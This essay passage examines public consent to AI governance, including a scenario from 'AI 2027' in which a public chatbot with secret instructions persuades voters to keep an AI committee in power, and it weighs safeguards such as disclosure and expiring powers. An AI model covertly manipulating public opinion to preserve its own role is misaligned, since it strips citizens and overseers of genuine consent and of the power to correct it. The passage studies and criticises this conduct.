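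Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". Early improvements win support, which leads to wider use, until people notice what they have given up and turn against it. In Nayler's Greece, the public instead moves from riots to acceptance. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it measured participants' reactions within minutes of reading a paragraph, and none of them had lived with the benefits or the loss of control. The comparison may also be unfair to AI. The text about human officials explained how they do the job now, and adding a paragraph on lost files and biased clerks might have lowered trust in them too.

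GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* notes that people's attitudes have many sides and that AI itself is a varied and changing concept, which weakens surveys about AI in general. Someone who answers in 2026 is probably picturing the chatbot on their phone, not a system that sets energy prices or runs an army. Even an 80% majority in a perfect poll would not authorise anything, because it would not limit the AI's powers, make anyone accountable for them or set a date for asking again.

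### Consent that an AI helped to win

The chatbot with secret instructions in *AI 2027* may have helped turn public opinion in favour of AI before the election. This matters because public approval serves two purposes, and persuasion by an AI can interfere with both.

First, majority approval is evidence that an arrangement is good for people. Suppose an arrangement is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 80% of good arrangements win a majority but only 20% of bad ones do. Learning that a majority approves then raises the chance that the arrangement is good from 50% to 80%. Now suppose a superhuman persuader can win a majority 95% of the time for either kind. Learning that a majority approves then leaves the chance at 50%. Voters would learn very little from a referendum on keeping Safer-∞ if Safer-∞ had campaigned in it.

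Approval also gives permission, and in that role it is harder to say when persuasion goes too far. Politicians persuade voters all the time, and an argument isn't improper just because it is very good. A surgeon can convince a patient with accurate facts without spoiling her consent, but he does spoil it if he hides the bonus he gets for operating or leaves out a risk she would want to know about. It is worse if every other doctor she could ask works for him. By that standard, the public chatbots in *AI 2027* spoil the consent they help to win.

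One way to judge such a case is to ask whether people would still agree after learning how the adviser had won them over. The government kept quiet about the chatbot's instructions, which suggests that it didn't want to find out. But the question has to be put to people the adviser hasn't already influenced, because a system that can persuade voters to keep a committee could probably also persuade them to forgive its methods.

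Even a perfectly honest AI adviser could decide an election if everyone used it. Lazar points out that software concentrates power, because a small influence over each person adds up when a single body influences everyone. If 150 million Americans asked the same adviser how to vote, and it changed the minds of one in fifty, it would sway 3 million people, more than Donald Trump's popular-vote margin in 2024.

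*AI 2027* proposes three safeguards for superhuman political advisers. The first is to publish the principles by which an adviser chooses what to say, which would have exposed the chatbot's instructions in May 2028 or stopped anyone from giving them. The second, sharing an adviser's abilities widely, is less useful here because it doesn't help citizens who all have the same slanted adviser. The third is for developers to allow the most powerful uses only while many people watch with the help of their own AIs. Its value depends on who is watching, since the committee's members already read the logs and they are the people who benefit from a contented public.

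Giving each citizen a personal AI to check the government's AI might help, but Danaher is sceptical. Most people can't build such an assistant, so they would depend on whoever did. He also points to teams of humans and computers playing chess, in which top players could be a handicap because they overruled the machine too often. A citizen might likewise get the best results by doing what her assistant told her, and understand no more than before. People may start doing this without deciding to. In round nine of the Global Dialogues, 30.6% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments for them, and the Collective Intelligence Project warns that surrender could become the default.

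Britain restricts what civil servants may do before an election so that the government can't use them to campaign. A similar rule could stop an AI adviser from arguing for its own role in the weeks before a vote. But if the adviser fell silent, voters would lose their best source on the question they had to decide. It could instead pass questions about its role to advisers built by the opposing sides and show both answers.

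A legislature could also make the AI's powers expire unless voters renewed them, so its supporters would have to make the case for renewal each time. In Nayler's republic, this would work only if someone still knew how to set energy prices without the AI.
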